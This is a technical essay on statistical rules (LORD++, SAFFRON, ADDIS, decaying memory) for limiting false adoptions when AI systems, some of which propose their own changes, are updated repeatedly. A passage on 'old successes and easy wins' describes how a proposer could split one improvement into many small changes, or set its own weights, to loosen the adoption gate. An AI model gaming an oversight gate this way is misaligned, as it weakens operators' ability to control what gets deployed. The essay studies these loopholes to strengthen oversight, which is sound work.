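# Controlling false adoptions in repeatedly updated AI systems: LORD, alpha-investing and the limits of their guarantees

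## Repeated update decisions and the false discovery rate

Developers keep changing an AI system's prompt, tools, code or underlying model weights while it is in service, and some systems now draft such changes themselves. Each time, a person or an automatic rule has to decide whether to keep the change. Over several years there will be many of these decisions, and some will be wrong because test scores are noisy.

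Statistical methods for online control of the false discovery rate are designed for sequences of this kind. They set a threshold for each decision in turn and aim to keep mistakes to a small, chosen share of all the changes kept. Two examples are LORD (short for "levels based on recent discovery") and its refinement, LORD++. The field developed around genetics, drug trials and website experiments. *Online Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2023), a review of these methods, notes that many large technology companies run tens of thousands of randomised comparisons a year to decide how to change their products.

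### The adoption loop

The version now in use is the incumbent. A proposer, which may be an engineer, a search program or a language model, produces a candidate, usually a modified version of the incumbent. An evaluation scores both, and a decision rule uses the scores to accept or reject the candidate. An accepted candidate becomes the incumbent that the next candidate has to beat. Otherwise the old version stays, and the proposer tries again. At one candidate a week, that makes 260 decisions in five years. Automated proposers reach that number much faster. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran experimental loops of 200 rounds, with up to eight candidates per round.

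*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop in commercial use at Keeta, a food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan, where a 31-billion-parameter model answers customers in seven regions. In each round, an external model inspects its conversations for failures, and training on repaired versions of those failures produces a candidate. The candidate then handles a frozen set of simulated customer cases, and its score is the average of the percentage of cases it handles correctly and the percentage of conversations without a confirmed fault. If it scores at least as high as the deployed version, it serves part of the real traffic alongside GPT-5.4, the commercial model the company wanted to replace, and a person gives final approval. Over five rounds, the fault rate in the simulated conversations fell from 6.42% to 1.97%.

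That is a large improvement, and there were only five decisions. But the gate is looser than it sounds, because a candidate of exactly the same true quality passes the "at least equal" offline test about half the time. The online stage compares the candidate with GPT-5.4, which gives little evidence of whether it beats the version it would replace.

In *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) change a model's harness, the software around it that runs commands and manages what the model sees, but not the model itself. Their program, RiseHarness, looks for tasks that the model passes on some runs and fails on others, drafts a change to the harness, and re-runs a development set of 100 terminal tasks several times. It adopts the change if the overall pass rate beats a declared baseline. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, four adopted changes raised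 the pass rate from 56.75% to 64%. This is benchmark research rather than a live service, but the adoption rule sets no limit on how long the program can run.

A third design explicitly allows for noise. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that may rewrite its own prompts and tools, subject to a gate outside its control. The gate passes a change if the score drops by no more than 0.03 on either of two task sets and the cost stays within 1.5 times the incumbent's. (The agent's one gated attempt to adopt a playbook it had written failed on cost.) The 0.03 band protects a good candidate from being rejected because of noise, but it also lets through a worthless one whose scores happen to stay inside the band.

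All three gates compare scores with a cut-off, but they don't establish how often a worthless candidate would clear it by chance, which is what hypothesis testing is for.

### What counts as a mistake

The test starts from the null hypothesis that the candidate is no better than the incumbent. Sun and colleagues define a system's performance as its average score, between 0 and 1 on each task, over the whole population of tasks it will face. The evaluation set is only a sample of that population. If Δ is the candidate's average minus the incumbent's, the null hypothesis is that Δ ≤ 0.

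Adopting a candidate means rejecting the null hypothesis that it is no better. A team would ordinarily say it "accepts" a candidate when it puts the candidate into service, but a statistician who accepts the null hypothesis (or, more carefully, fails to reject it) turns the candidate away. The statistical literature calls every rejection of a null hypothesis a "discovery", even when the null hypothesis is true. A false adoption is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which means the team put into service a candidate that was no better.

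A p-value is a number computed from the evaluation so that, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance of it being at or below any level a is at most a. Suppose the two versions give different results on 20 tasks, and the candidate is the one that succeeds on 15 of them. If the candidate is no better, it has at most an even chance of winning each disagreement, so the p-value is the probability of 15 or more heads in 20 fair coin flips, about 0.021. Under a rule that adopts whenever the p-value is at most 0.05, a candidate that is no better therefore has at most a 5% chance of being adopted. The share of adopted candidates that are real improvements is not necessarily 95%, because it depends on how many good candidates the proposer produces, which the p-value does not measure.

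There are two standard ways to measure error over a long series of decisions. Let R be the number of adoptions so far and V the number of false ones. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability that V is at least 1. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V / max(R, 1), which is the expected share of adoptions that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no adoptions. (The marginal FDR, a related measure, divides the expected number of false adoptions by the expected number of adoptions.) A system that has made 40 adoptions, two of them false, has already failed by the familywise standard, but its false share is 5%, which many operators would accept. Because the FDR is an average over possible runs, the false share in a single run can be well above it.

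### A hundred worthless candidates

Suppose a proposer produces 100 candidates, none better than the incumbent, and we test each at the 0.05 level. If each test has exactly a 5% chance of a false adoption, the expected number of false adoptions is 100 × 0.05 = 5. If the tests are also independent, the chance of no false adoptions is 0.95^100, or about 0.006, so the chance of at least one is about 99.4%. Every adoption here is false, so the FDR is also about 99.4%.

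A more realistic proposer has some good ideas. If 10 of the 100 candidates are real improvements and the test catches 80% of those, the operator can expect 8 true adoptions and 4.5 false ones, so about 36% of the expected adoptions are mistakes. If the 10 real improvements are instead spread over 1,000 candidates, as might happen once the easy gains are gone, the operator can still expect 8 true adoptions but 49.5 false ones. The false share rises to 86%, even though the level of each test is unchanged. Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, state more generally that if the number of true effects is bounded and testing continues without regard to earlier results, false discoveries eventually outnumber true ones.

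*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) shows this effect in self-modifying agents. The experiments ran small language models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) with prompts that another model repeatedly edited, and kept every edit that raised the score on the same 40 problems. In a setting with no real improvement to find, this rule adopted between 13 and 21 changes per run. A separate audit classed 72% to 100% of them as false, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. The audit used only 120 problems, so its classification of any single edit is unreliable, but the rule clearly adopted changes often.

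Sun and colleagues could judge updates more precisely because they had 50,000 held-out examples from a forest-cover classification task. When rules reused the same 2,000 examples to decide on updates, up to 20.7% of their adoptions were false. A set five times as large lowered that share only to about 14% for the worst rule. Yet the simplest rule, which adopts the best-looking candidate whenever it shows any gain, finished 7.04 percentage points above its starting system, about the same as the 7.02-point gain from Sun and colleagues' own error-controlled method. False adoptions did no visible harm to the final score in that update loop, so the case for controlling them has to rest on other harms. Robertson and colleagues mention changes that are expensive or disruptive to users, and every replacement of a live system involves some expense or disruption.

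ZayxShawn argues that a proper test of each candidate is enough, with no correction across candidates, having found that a correction across rounds sometimes missed the one genuine improvement on offer. The forest-cover experiment lends this some support: a rule that tested every candidate at 0.05 made only 4 false adoptions among roughly 190, over 30 runs. A worthless candidate passes such a test at most 5% of the time, and reaches that rate only if it exactly ties with the incumbent. Plainly worse candidates pass less often, and most proposals in that experiment were probably plainly worse. The good result therefore depended on the proposer. ZayxShawn states that the guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so the limit on expected false adoptions grows with every worthless candidate tested. An operator who cannot say how many of next year's candidates will be worthless has no bound on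 the share of adoptions that will be false.

### Why the usual corrections do not fit

The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. For 100 candidates and a familywise error rate of 0.05, each candidate needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less. The chance of any false adoption is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 0.05 even if the tests are related. However, the correction requires the number of tests to be known in advance, and a system in open-ended service has no fixed number of tests.

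A variant called alpha-spending gets around this. The operator chooses an endless list of significance levels that add up to 0.05 and uses one for each candidate. Javanmard and Montanari give the example of a list that halves at each step. By the twentieth candidate, the level is 0.05/2^20, or about 0.00000005, and a candidate would need at least 25 disagreements to pass, even if it won them all. Dividing 0.05 by t(t + 1) at the t-th test makes the levels shrink more slowly and also keeps the total within 0.05, but the level at the hundredth test is still only about 0.000005. The levels in any such list must shrink towards zero, because infinitely many positive numbers cannot otherwise have a finite sum, so the system becomes harder to improve the longer it is in service.

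How much a Bonferroni correction limits improvement depends on the amount of evaluation data. Sun and colleagues tested a Bonferroni-style rule that split a significance level of 0.05 evenly over the 1,600 possible comparisons in a run. It made no false adoptions. With 2,000 evaluation examples, it averaged only 1.3 adoptions per run, and the system gained 2.35 points, compared with about 7 under less strict rules. With 10,000 examples, it averaged 6.5 adoptions per run, and the system gained 6.90 points. An operator with plentiful data and a known, modest number of candidates could reasonably use Bonferroni.

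The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, is the standard way to control the FDR instead. It takes all n p-values together and sorts them from smallest to largest. It then finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most α × i/n, where α is the FDR that the user will tolerate, and rejects the null hypotheses for the first i p-values. The threshold is higher when more of the p-values are small, which is why the procedure rejects more null hypotheses than Bonferroni does.

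But the verdict on each candidate depends on all the others, including those that have not arrived yet. Suppose α = 0.05 and the first candidate has a p-value of 0.039, so it passes on its own. Then a second candidate arrives with a p-value of 0.60. The smaller of the two p-values now has to be at most 0.025, so the first candidate fails and its adoption should be withdrawn. Three more candidates arrive, with p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The fourth smallest of the five p-values has to be at most 0.04, so the first candidate passes again.

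A geneticist with a spreadsheet can tolerate that. In an adoption loop the second candidate was built on the first and compared with it, so withdrawing the first leaves a p-value that refers to a version no longer in service. Restoring an old version does not undo what the new one did, either. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026)]] 

describes a staged release in which a candidate that has passed its audit first runs as a "canary", under limited traffic and permissions, and gives way to the incumbent again if it fails there. As *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* also warns, such a rollback cannot reverse irreversible effects on the outside world. Nor does it help much to save up candidates and judge them in batches. Good changes would sit idle in the meantime, and no candidate in a batch could build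 on another.

The loop needs a rule that sets the significance level for the current candidate from past decisions alone, without knowing how many candidates will follow, and never revises a decision. Statisticians call this online testing. It differs from sequential testing, in which data on one hypothesis accumulate until the experimenter stops. Robertson and colleagues note that the two combine easily, since each candidate can have its own sequential test at a level set by the online rule.

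### From alpha-investing to LORD++

Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed the first online rule of this type, alpha-investing, in 2008. It treats the permitted error as wealth. Each test uses up some wealth and each rejection restores some, so testing can continue indefinitely without the levels dwindling to nothing, as long as discoveries keep coming. A rejection can restore wealth because it enlarges the denominator of the false share, which leaves room for more errors in the numerator. In 2014 Ehud Aharoni and Saharon Rosset extended the idea to a family of rules called generalised alpha-investing. Foster and Stine's guarantee covered only the marginal FDR, however, and Javanmard and Montanari presented their 2015 paper as the first to control the FDR itself in this setting. It contained two rules, LOND and LORD. In LOND the level rises with the number of discoveries so far, and in LORD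 it depends on the time since the latest one. In 2017 Aaditya Ramdas, Fanny Yang, Martin Wainwright and Michael Jordan showed that rules of this family could restore more wealth after each rejection and still keep their guarantee. LORD++ is the version of LORD with this improvement. Javanmard and Montanari published a broader treatment in 2018, which also covered the probability that the false share ever exceeds a chosen limit.

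## How LORD and LORD++ spend and renew the significance budget

LORD++ computes every threshold from a single formula. Before the first candidate arrives, the operator fixes the target α for the false discovery rate, the starting wealth W0 (between 0 and α), and a schedule γ_1, γ_2, γ_3, and so on. The schedule is a non-increasing sequence of positive numbers that add up to 1, and it sets how quickly wealth is spent. If γ_1 is 0.6, then 60% of any new wealth goes to the next test.

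At step t, the procedure works out the threshold α_t from the step number and the steps at which earlier adoptions happened, and deducts α_t from the wealth. The operator adopts the candidate if its p-value is at most α_t, and the wealth then rises by a fixed reward. Otherwise the incumbent stays and the wealth gets nothing back. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, give the threshold as

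α_t = γ_t·W0 + (α − W0)·γ_(t−τ1) + α·Σ_(j≥2) γ_(t−τj)

where τj is the step of the j-th adoption, and only adoptions before step t count.

The term γ_t·W0 is the part of the starting wealth allocated to test t. Because the γ values add up to 1, these parts never total more than W0. The first adoption adds α − W0, which is spread over the tests that follow. The next test gets a fraction γ_1 of this amount, the test after that gets γ_2, and so on. Each later adoption adds the full α, which is spread over subsequent tests in the same way. A candidate tested after several adoptions gets a share of each of these amounts, added together.

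The first reward is smaller because the first adoption leaves the denominator of the false share, max(R, 1), at 1 and so makes no extra room for errors. The starting wealth and the first reward together may therefore come to no more than α. Each later adoption adds another α to the testing budget. After R adoptions, the thresholds used so far add up to at most α × R, or at most α if there are no adoptions yet. The proof of error control uses this inequality.

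The LORD++ threshold never exceeds α, however many adoptions came before, so at its most lenient the procedure treats a candidate as a fixed 0.05 rule would. The strength of the evidence doesn't affect the budget beyond whether the candidate passes. A p-value of 0.000001 adds as much to the budget as one that only just passes, and a near miss uses as much of it as a clear failure.

### A worked ledger

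This example uses α = 0.05, W0 = 0.025 and γ_j = 6/(π²j²). The γ_j values sum to 1, and the first three are about 0.608, 0.152 and 0.068. The p-values in the table are invented, and no candidate between steps 7 and 19 passes.

| Step | p-value | Threshold | Decision | Wealth afterwards | Threshold with no adoptions at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.0152 | keep incumbent | 0.0098 | 0.0152 |
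| 2 | 0.030 | 0.0038 | keep incumbent | 0.0060 | 0.0038 |
| 3 | 0.0010 | 0.0017 | adopt | 0.0293 | 0.0017 |
| 4 | 0.0090 | 0.0161 | adopt | 0.0632 | 0.0009 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.0348 | keep incumbent | 0.0284 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.0097 | keep incumbent | 0.0187 | 0.0004 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.0002 | keep incumbent | 0.0035 | 0.00004 |

At step 5, the starting wealth contributes 0.025 × γ_5, or about 0.0006, to the threshold. The adoption at step 3 contributes 0.025 × γ_2, about 0.0038, and the adoption at step 4 contributes 0.05 × γ_1, about 0.0304. The threshold is their sum, 0.0348. The first five thresholds add up to 0.0716, which is within the 0.10 that two adoptions allow.

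The same evidence can lead to different decisions at different steps. The earlier candidate with 15 wins in 20 disagreements, whose p-value was about 0.021, would pass at step 5 of this ledger and fail at every other step shown. The candidate adopted at step 4, with a p-value of 0.0090, would have failed at step 2 or 3. The difference is due to its timing, just after a success, and not to its quality.

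Until the first adoption, LORD++ is simply alpha-spending with a total of W0, as the last column shows.

### LORD 1, 2 and 3

Javanmard and Montanari (2017) define three versions of LORD in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, the preprint of their broader treatment. All three spend the starting wealth in the same way until the first adoption and add the same reward b0 for every adoption. To control the FDR, the sum of W0 and b0 must be at most α, so b0 is 0.025 with the settings above.

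The versions differ in what they spend after an adoption. LORD 1 looks only at the latest adoption and sets the threshold at b0 times γ_k, where k is the number of steps since then. Whatever remained from earlier adoptions goes unused. LORD 2 adds up the contributions of the starting wealth and of every past adoption, as LORD++ does. LORD 3 takes all the wealth in hand just after the latest adoption and spreads that sum over the following tests. Applied to the p-values in the ledger, the rules give these thresholds:

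| Rule | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORD 1 | 0.0152 | 0.0152 | 0.0038 |
| LORD 2 | 0.0161 | 0.0196 | 0.0059 |
| LORD 3 | 0.0178 | 0.0222 | 0.0055 |
| LORD++ | 0.0161 | 0.0348 | 0.0097 |

LORD 1 and LORD 2 are monotone, meaning that an extra past adoption never lowers a later threshold. The theorem on FDR control requires this property, which LORD 3 does not always have. Javanmard and Montanari nevertheless used LORD 3 in their experiments, where the FDR stayed below the target. An operator who wants the theorem's guarantee as well as support from simulations would need a different rule.

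LORD++ is LORD 2 with a reward of α instead of α − W0 from the second adoption on, so for the same history of adoptions it never sets a lower threshold than LORD 2. Javanmard and Montanari had noted that the larger reward gives more power to detect real effects, but they could prove only weaker kinds of error control for it. Ramdas and colleagues later proved that only the first reward has to be small.

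The size of this gain depends on W0. After 40 adoptions, LORD 2 with W0 = 0.025 has had 1.025 to spend in total, and LORD++ has had 2.0. If W0 is 0.005, LORD 2 has had 1.805 and the difference is much smaller. LORD 2 is still used in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025), a software design for automated research, which acknowledges that LORD 2 is more conservative than LORD++.

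### Choosing the schedule and the starting wealth

Any schedule that meets the conditions gives the same guarantee, so the choice affects only how many real improvements the tests detect. A steep schedule suits a stream in which good candidates come often or in clusters, because it spends most of each reward soon after it is earned, when the next success is likely to be near. When good candidates are rare, a flat schedule leaves more of each reward for later tests.

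Javanmard and Montanari made this precise with a model in which every hypothesis has the same fixed chance of being a real effect. They derived a lower bound on the share of real effects that LORD detects. It is, roughly, one divided by the average wait between discoveries for a slightly weaker rule that starts from b0 after each discovery. They then looked for the schedule that makes a simplified form of this bound as large as possible. For normally distributed test statistics, this led them to

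γ_j = C·log(max(j, 2)) / (j·exp(√(log j)))

with C chosen so that the values add up to 1. It has become the usual default. (They give C as about 0.0772 and Ramdas and colleagues as 0.0722. Either value keeps the sum below 1, so either is safe.)

This default schedule is very flat. With W0 = 0.025, its first threshold is about 0.0013, less than a tenth of the 0.0152 in the ledger, and its thresholds exceed those of the inverse-square schedule only from step 16. Over the first 20 tests without an adoption, the default spends about 14% of the starting wealth, while the inverse-square schedule spends 97%. After 260 tests, or five years of weekly candidates, the default has still spent only about a quarter. It was tested on streams of 3,000 hypotheses. For a system that will see a few hundred candidates, a steeper schedule makes better use of the budget.

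Ramdas and colleagues suggest a starting wealth W0 of α/2, while Javanmard and Montanari used α/10 in their experiments. If W0 is too small, the procedure may use it up before the first success. In the original LORD, however, a large W0 reduces every later reward. In LORD++ it reduces only the first, and after the first adoption the total income is α × R whatever W0 was. The case for a small W0 is therefore weaker under LORD++, unless the operator is confident that an early candidate will be very good.

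All of these settings must be fixed before testing starts. An operator who changes the schedule after seeing a promising p-value is choosing the threshold to fit the result, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### SAFFRON and ADDIS

LORD++ deducts the full threshold from the budget for every test, although only a worthless candidate can become a false adoption. When many candidates are good, it spends much of the budget on errors that cannot happen. *SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much of the spending went on worthless candidates and deducts only that. A test with a p-value at or below a cut-off λ, by default 1/2, uses none of the budget. A test with a higher p-value uses the threshold divided by 1 − λ, which is double the threshold at the default λ. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent has a p-value above 1/2 half of the time, so on average testing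 it uses as much of the budget as under LORD++. A clearly better candidate almost never has such a high p-value, so testing it uses almost none. But SAFFRON multiplies the whole budget by 1 − λ at the outset, so the first threshold in the ledger would be 0.0076 instead of 0.0152. In simulations of 1,000 tests by Robertson and colleagues, SAFFRON detected more real effects than LORD++ once these made up more than about 5% of the hypotheses. Unlike the thresholds of LORD++, those of SAFFRON can rise above α.

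SAFFRON loses its advantage when many candidates are plainly worse than the incumbent. Their p-values cluster near 1, so SAFFRON charges double for almost all of them, although they had little chance of passing. Tian and Ramdas (2019) consider this very likely when a company compares a new idea with an existing system. Their procedure, ADDIS, adds a second cut-off τ, by default 1/2, and discards any p-value above it as if the test had never happened. With λ now at 1/4, it charges four times the threshold for p-values between 1/4 and 1/2 and nothing for those below. A candidate that ties with the incumbent lands in that range a quarter of the time, so its average charge again equals the threshold. The opening budget shrinks to a quarter, which would make the first threshold in the ledger 0.0038. In Robertson and colleagues' simulations, where the null hypotheses were of this kind, ADDIS detected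 more real effects than SAFFRON except when almost all the hypotheses were real effects.

ADDIS looks well suited to an adoption loop whose proposer makes many bad suggestions, as the one in the forest-cover experiment probably did. But it requires a stronger condition on the p-values than LORD++ does. Among true nulls with p-values below the cut-off, the p-value divided by the cut-off must be a valid p-value. Standard one-sided tests of a normal mean meet this condition. P-values computed from small counts of wins and losses can violate it, because they can take only certain values.

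An operator can also recover some of the overcharge by learning later which candidates were good. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) identifies LORD++'s charge for every test as a major reason its actual FDR falls below its target. It proposes versions of LORD++ and SAFFRON that use feedback to recover wealth for later tests. An operator who learns from live traffic whether an adopted candidate helped would have such feedback, though it would often be late and noisy.

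### When the wealth runs out

In the ledger, a stream with no adoptions has used 97% of its starting wealth by step 20. The threshold is then about 0.00004, so a candidate would have to win 15 disagreements out of 15 to pass. The remaining 0.0007 has to cover all later tests. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues call this condition "alpha-death". The procedure is still running, but in practice it will adopt a candidate only if the evidence is overwhelming.

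The threshold can still recover. One adoption at step 20 would raise it to about 0.0152 at step 21, which is where it started. But that adoption is hard to get when most real improvements are modest. A larger evaluation set helps because the same true gain then produces a much smaller p-value. A flatter schedule also helps by delaying the problem, but it makes the early tests stricter.

A low balance may mean that the proposer has run out of good ideas, in which case the operator wants a strict threshold, or that the ideas are good but the evaluation is too small to detect them. The operator cannot tell which from the balance alone. Ramdas and colleagues suggest that a company with little wealth left should pause and investigate which happened. They consider an exhausted budget reasonable for a fixed collection of hypotheses, since the analyst has made all the rejections that the data allow,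 but a company that expects to keep testing for years is unlikely to accept running out.

### Old successes and easy wins

A run of successes creates the opposite problem. If each of the first ten candidates in the ledger passes, the eleventh is tested at a threshold of 0.047, three times the first candidate's threshold. Javanmard and Montanari describe this general pattern, in which the burden of proof falls as rejections accumulate. It can be useful with a fixed set of hypotheses. They found that an online rule can detect more real effects than the offline Benjamini–Hochberg procedure if those effects are rare and the analyst tests the most promising hypotheses first.

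In a live system, events determine the order of the tests, and a good period may end. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues use "piggybacking" to describe a string of bad decisions made possible by earlier successes. Suppose a system makes 95 sound adoptions in its first two years, then runs out of easy gains and makes five more in the third year, all false. The overall false share is 5%, exactly on target, even though every change in the third year was a mistake. The FDR doesn't reveal this because it gives an adoption from two years ago the same weight as one from last week.

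Ramdas and colleagues produced piggybacking in a simulation with 1,000 tests of mostly real effects, followed by 1,000 tests of mostly null hypotheses. Under LORD++, the false share of recent discoveries rose sharply after the change, although the procedure controls the FDR over the whole run. *Online FDR Controlling procedures for statistical SIS Model* (2026), which applies online testing to COVID-19 data, still lists alpha-death and piggybacking as well-documented weaknesses of alpha-investing.

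A proposer can also create the good period itself. LORD++ adds to the budget for each adoption, whatever its size, so splitting one large improvement into several smaller ones earns more. Suppose a change to a coding agent fixes 100 test tasks and breaks none. If the proposer submits it whole as the first candidate, the total income rises to 0.05 and the second candidate faces a threshold of 0.019. If the proposer splits it into ten changes that each fix ten tasks and break none, each has a p-value of about 0.001. All ten pass, the total income rises to 0.50, and the next candidate faces a threshold of 0.047. The system is no better than with the single change, but it has ten times the budget to spend on doubtful candidates.

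This does not violate the theorem, since ten true adoptions allow half a false one on average at a target of 5%. But the operator presumably cares about the harm a false adoption does, and ten small fixes may not make up for one bad replacement of the underlying model. The proposer doesn't have to intend this, because a search program that looks for whatever passes most easily will produce small, safe fixes.

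Ramdas, Yang and colleagues found a related incentive when they let users give each hypothesis a prior weight. A higher weight makes rejection easier but lowers the reward. In their simulation, giving real effects weights below 1 worked better, because most of them were strong enough to pass anyway and their larger rewards added more wealth for later tests.

The same paper offers a partial remedy, penalty weights, which state how important each test is. A discovery with weight u counts as u discoveries in both the numerator and the denominator of the false share, and after the first adoption it can raise the wealth by at most u × α. If each of the ten small fixes had a weight of 0.1, an adoption would add at most 0.005, and splitting the improvement would gain very little. The user has to set each weight before seeing the p-value, and the guarantee then covers the weighted false share instead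 of the unweighted one. A proposer that sets the weights for its own changes could undo the remedy. Alternatively, an operator could require related changes to arrive as one candidate, although a bundle may hide a harmful change among useful ones.

### Decaying memory

To deal with piggybacking, Ramdas and colleagues proposed an error measure called the decaying-memory FDR. The user chooses a factor δ, at most 1, and an adoption made k steps ago has weight δ^k. If V^δ and R^δ are the weighted counts of false adoptions and all adoptions, the measure is the expected value of V^δ / max(R^δ, 1). It equals the ordinary FDR when δ = 1.

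With δ = 0.99, an adoption loses half its weight in about 69 steps. In the example with 95 sound adoptions and five false ones, suppose the sound ones were all made 200 steps ago and the false ones are new. The sound adoptions then have a total weight of about 12.7 and the false ones a total weight of 5, so the false share is 28% instead of 5%. An operator who monitors this measure would see a problem that is hard to see in the ordinary FDR, which weights old and new adoptions equally.

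The corresponding procedure, mem-LORD++, multiplies each past reward's contribution to the threshold by δ for every step since the adoption. The starting wealth does not decay until the first adoption, so a new system is no worse off than under LORD++. At step 5 of the ledger, the threshold falls only from 0.0348 to 0.0344, but the difference grows as the adoptions get older. In the simulation where real effects suddenly became rare, mem-LORD++ with δ = 0.99 removed most of the spike in recent false discoveries, but it also detected fewer of the real effects that still occurred later.

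Decay alone makes the shortage of wealth worse, because mem-LORD++ never gives a higher threshold than LORD++ for the same history. Ramdas and colleagues therefore added a pause. When the wealth becomes too low, the operator stops testing while the weight of past adoptions, R^δ, keeps shrinking. Once R^δ is small enough, the operator restarts the procedure with a fresh W0. They tested this on a stream in which only 1% of hypotheses corresponded to real effects, pausing when the wealth fell below 5% of W0 and restarting when R^δ fell below 0.1. Without the pause, mem-LORD++ ran out of wealth and made no more discoveries. With the pause, it restarted and could find later effects.

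The pause can be long, because after a single adoption R^δ takes about 230 steps to fall from 1 to 0.1 when δ is 0.99. That is a short wait for a website that runs many experiments a day, but at one step a week it is more than four years. An operator with few candidates needs a much smaller δ, or needs to count steps in days instead of candidates.

Later papers have extended decaying memory to other procedures. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) applies it to ADDIS, and *SCORE* (2026) to new variants of LORD and SAFFRON. Decaying memory suits monitoring because last year's alarms are little guide to whether today's are reliable. Adopted changes, unlike alarms, stay in the system, so the operator may still be running a false adoption from 300 steps ago even though it has almost no weight in the measure.

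Ramdas and colleagues also mention a simpler alternative, restarting the procedure at fixed intervals such as a calendar year or a financial quarter. This prevents permanent exhaustion of the budget and is easy to administer, but the guarantee then holds separately for each period. Suppose every candidate is worthless and the operator restarts each January with W0 = 0.025. The chance of a false adoption, which equals the FDR in such a stream, is at most about 2.5% in any one year. Over ten years it can reach 22%, more than four times the operator's 5% target.

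## What the LORD++ theorem promises and why it holds

An operator can't count false adoptions directly, because the ledger doesn't show which adopted candidates were really no better. The theorem works instead from the spending limit of LORD++. If R(t) is the number of adoptions in the first t steps, then at every step

(α_1 + α_2 + … + α_t) / max(R(t), 1) ≤ α

This ratio never exceeds α, whatever the p-values are. By step 20 of the worked ledger it is 0.048, below the limit of 0.05.

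Ramdas and colleagues interpret the ratio as an estimate of the false share. A worthless candidate should have at most an α_j chance of passing a test at threshold α_j, so on average the thresholds add up to at least the number of false adoptions. The estimate tends to be too high because it also includes the thresholds of good candidates. It is safe only if the p-values meet certain conditions. A fairly mild condition is enough to control the marginal FDR (mFDR), but controlling the FDR itself requires a much stricter one.

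### Control of the marginal FDR

The mFDR is E[V(t)] / E[max(R(t), 1)], where V(t) is the number of false adoptions in the first t steps and E is the expected value.

The condition it needs is conditional super-uniformity, which requires a worthless candidate's p-value to be valid given everything known before the test. For every worthless candidate j,

P(P_j ≤ α_j | past) ≤ α_j

The theorem requires that a worthless candidate have no more than its stated chance of passing, whatever happened earlier. Reusing test tasks can break this condition, because earlier results then give information about how the next candidate will score.

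The proof takes four lines, with the first two sums running over worthless candidates only:

- E[V(t)] = Σ P(P_j ≤ α_j), because each false adoption is a worthless candidate that passed.
- This is at most Σ E[α_j], by conditional super-uniformity averaged over all possible pasts.
- That is at most E[α_1 + … + α_t], which adds the thresholds of the good candidates.
- And that is at most α × E[max(R(t), 1)], by the spending limit.

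Dividing by E[max(R(t), 1)] gives mFDR ≤ α. The argument does not require the p-values to be independent or later thresholds to rise with earlier adoptions, so it also covers LORD 3.

The third line of the proof introduces the loss that SAFFRON is designed to recover. For example, if half of the expected spending goes on good candidates, the mFDR is at most α/2.

### Why the FDR needs stronger conditions

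The mFDR is the expected number of false adoptions divided by the expected number of adoptions, whereas the FDR is the expected proportion of adoptions that are false. Javanmard and Montanari warn that the two can differ greatly when results vary a lot between runs, and that the mFDR does not correspond to any quantity in a single run. Suppose half of all possible runs end with 39 sound adoptions and the other half with a single false one. The expected number of false adoptions is 0.5 and the expected number of adoptions is 20, so the mFDR is 2.5%. The FDR is 50%, because the false proportion is 0% in half the runs and 100% in the rest.

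A proof of FDR control has to rule out this pattern, in which false adoptions occur mainly in runs with few adoptions. Ramdas and colleagues rule it out under two conditions. The p-value of each worthless candidate must be independent of all the other p-values, including later ones. The thresholds must also be monotone, meaning that an extra adoption never lowers a later threshold.

They compare the actual series with an imaginary one in which worthless candidate j has a p-value of 0 and all other p-values stay the same. Let R be the number of adoptions in the actual series and R′ the number in the imaginary one.

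1. If the operator actually adopted candidate j, the two series have identical decisions, so R = R′. The contribution of candidate j to the false share is therefore 1/R′ if it passed and 0 if it did not.
2. The value of P_j has no effect on R′, because the imaginary series replaces it. If P_j is also independent of the other p-values, knowing R′ tells us nothing about whether candidate j will pass. The expected contribution is then at most the expected value of α_j/R′.
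3. Because the thresholds are monotone, the guaranteed adoption of candidate j can only lead to more adoptions later. R′ is therefore at least max(R, 1), and α_j/R′ is at most α_j/max(R, 1).

Summing these contributions over the worthless candidates shows that the FDR is at most the expected value of (α_1 + … + α_t)/max(R, 1). The spending limit keeps this ratio at or below α, so the FDR is also at most α.

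Under the same conditions, Ramdas and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that the expected value of (V + W)/max(R, 1) is at most α, where W is the unspent wealth. An operator who leaves a lot of wealth unspent, which is likely with the flat default schedule, therefore has an FDR below the target. This is safer than planned, but the operator is probably turning away improvements that the target would have allowed.

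### When later candidates depend on earlier adoptions

The FDR theorem assumes that the set of true null hypotheses is fixed before testing starts. This suits A/B tests on unrelated parts of a website, which Robertson and colleagues give as their example of independent hypotheses. In an adoption loop, whether a null hypothesis is true is random. For candidate 50, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the incumbent at step 50. That incumbent depends on the first 49 decisions, and the proposer may also have designed candidate 50 in response to them.

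The mFDR proof can handle this if "the past" includes everything that shaped the candidate, not just the list of decisions. Once the candidate and the incumbent are fixed, so is whether the candidate is better. If the operator then draws fresh evaluation data, a worthless candidate has at most its stated chance of passing, given that past. The sum over worthless candidates becomes a sum over all steps, with each step multiplied by 1 if its candidate is worthless and 0 if it is not. The past determines this factor before the test, so the rest of the proof is unchanged.

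The FDR proof fails even with fresh data, because step 2 requires that candidate j not affect later p-values. If adopting a bad change sends the proposer in an unproductive direction, later candidates will be worse and their p-values larger.

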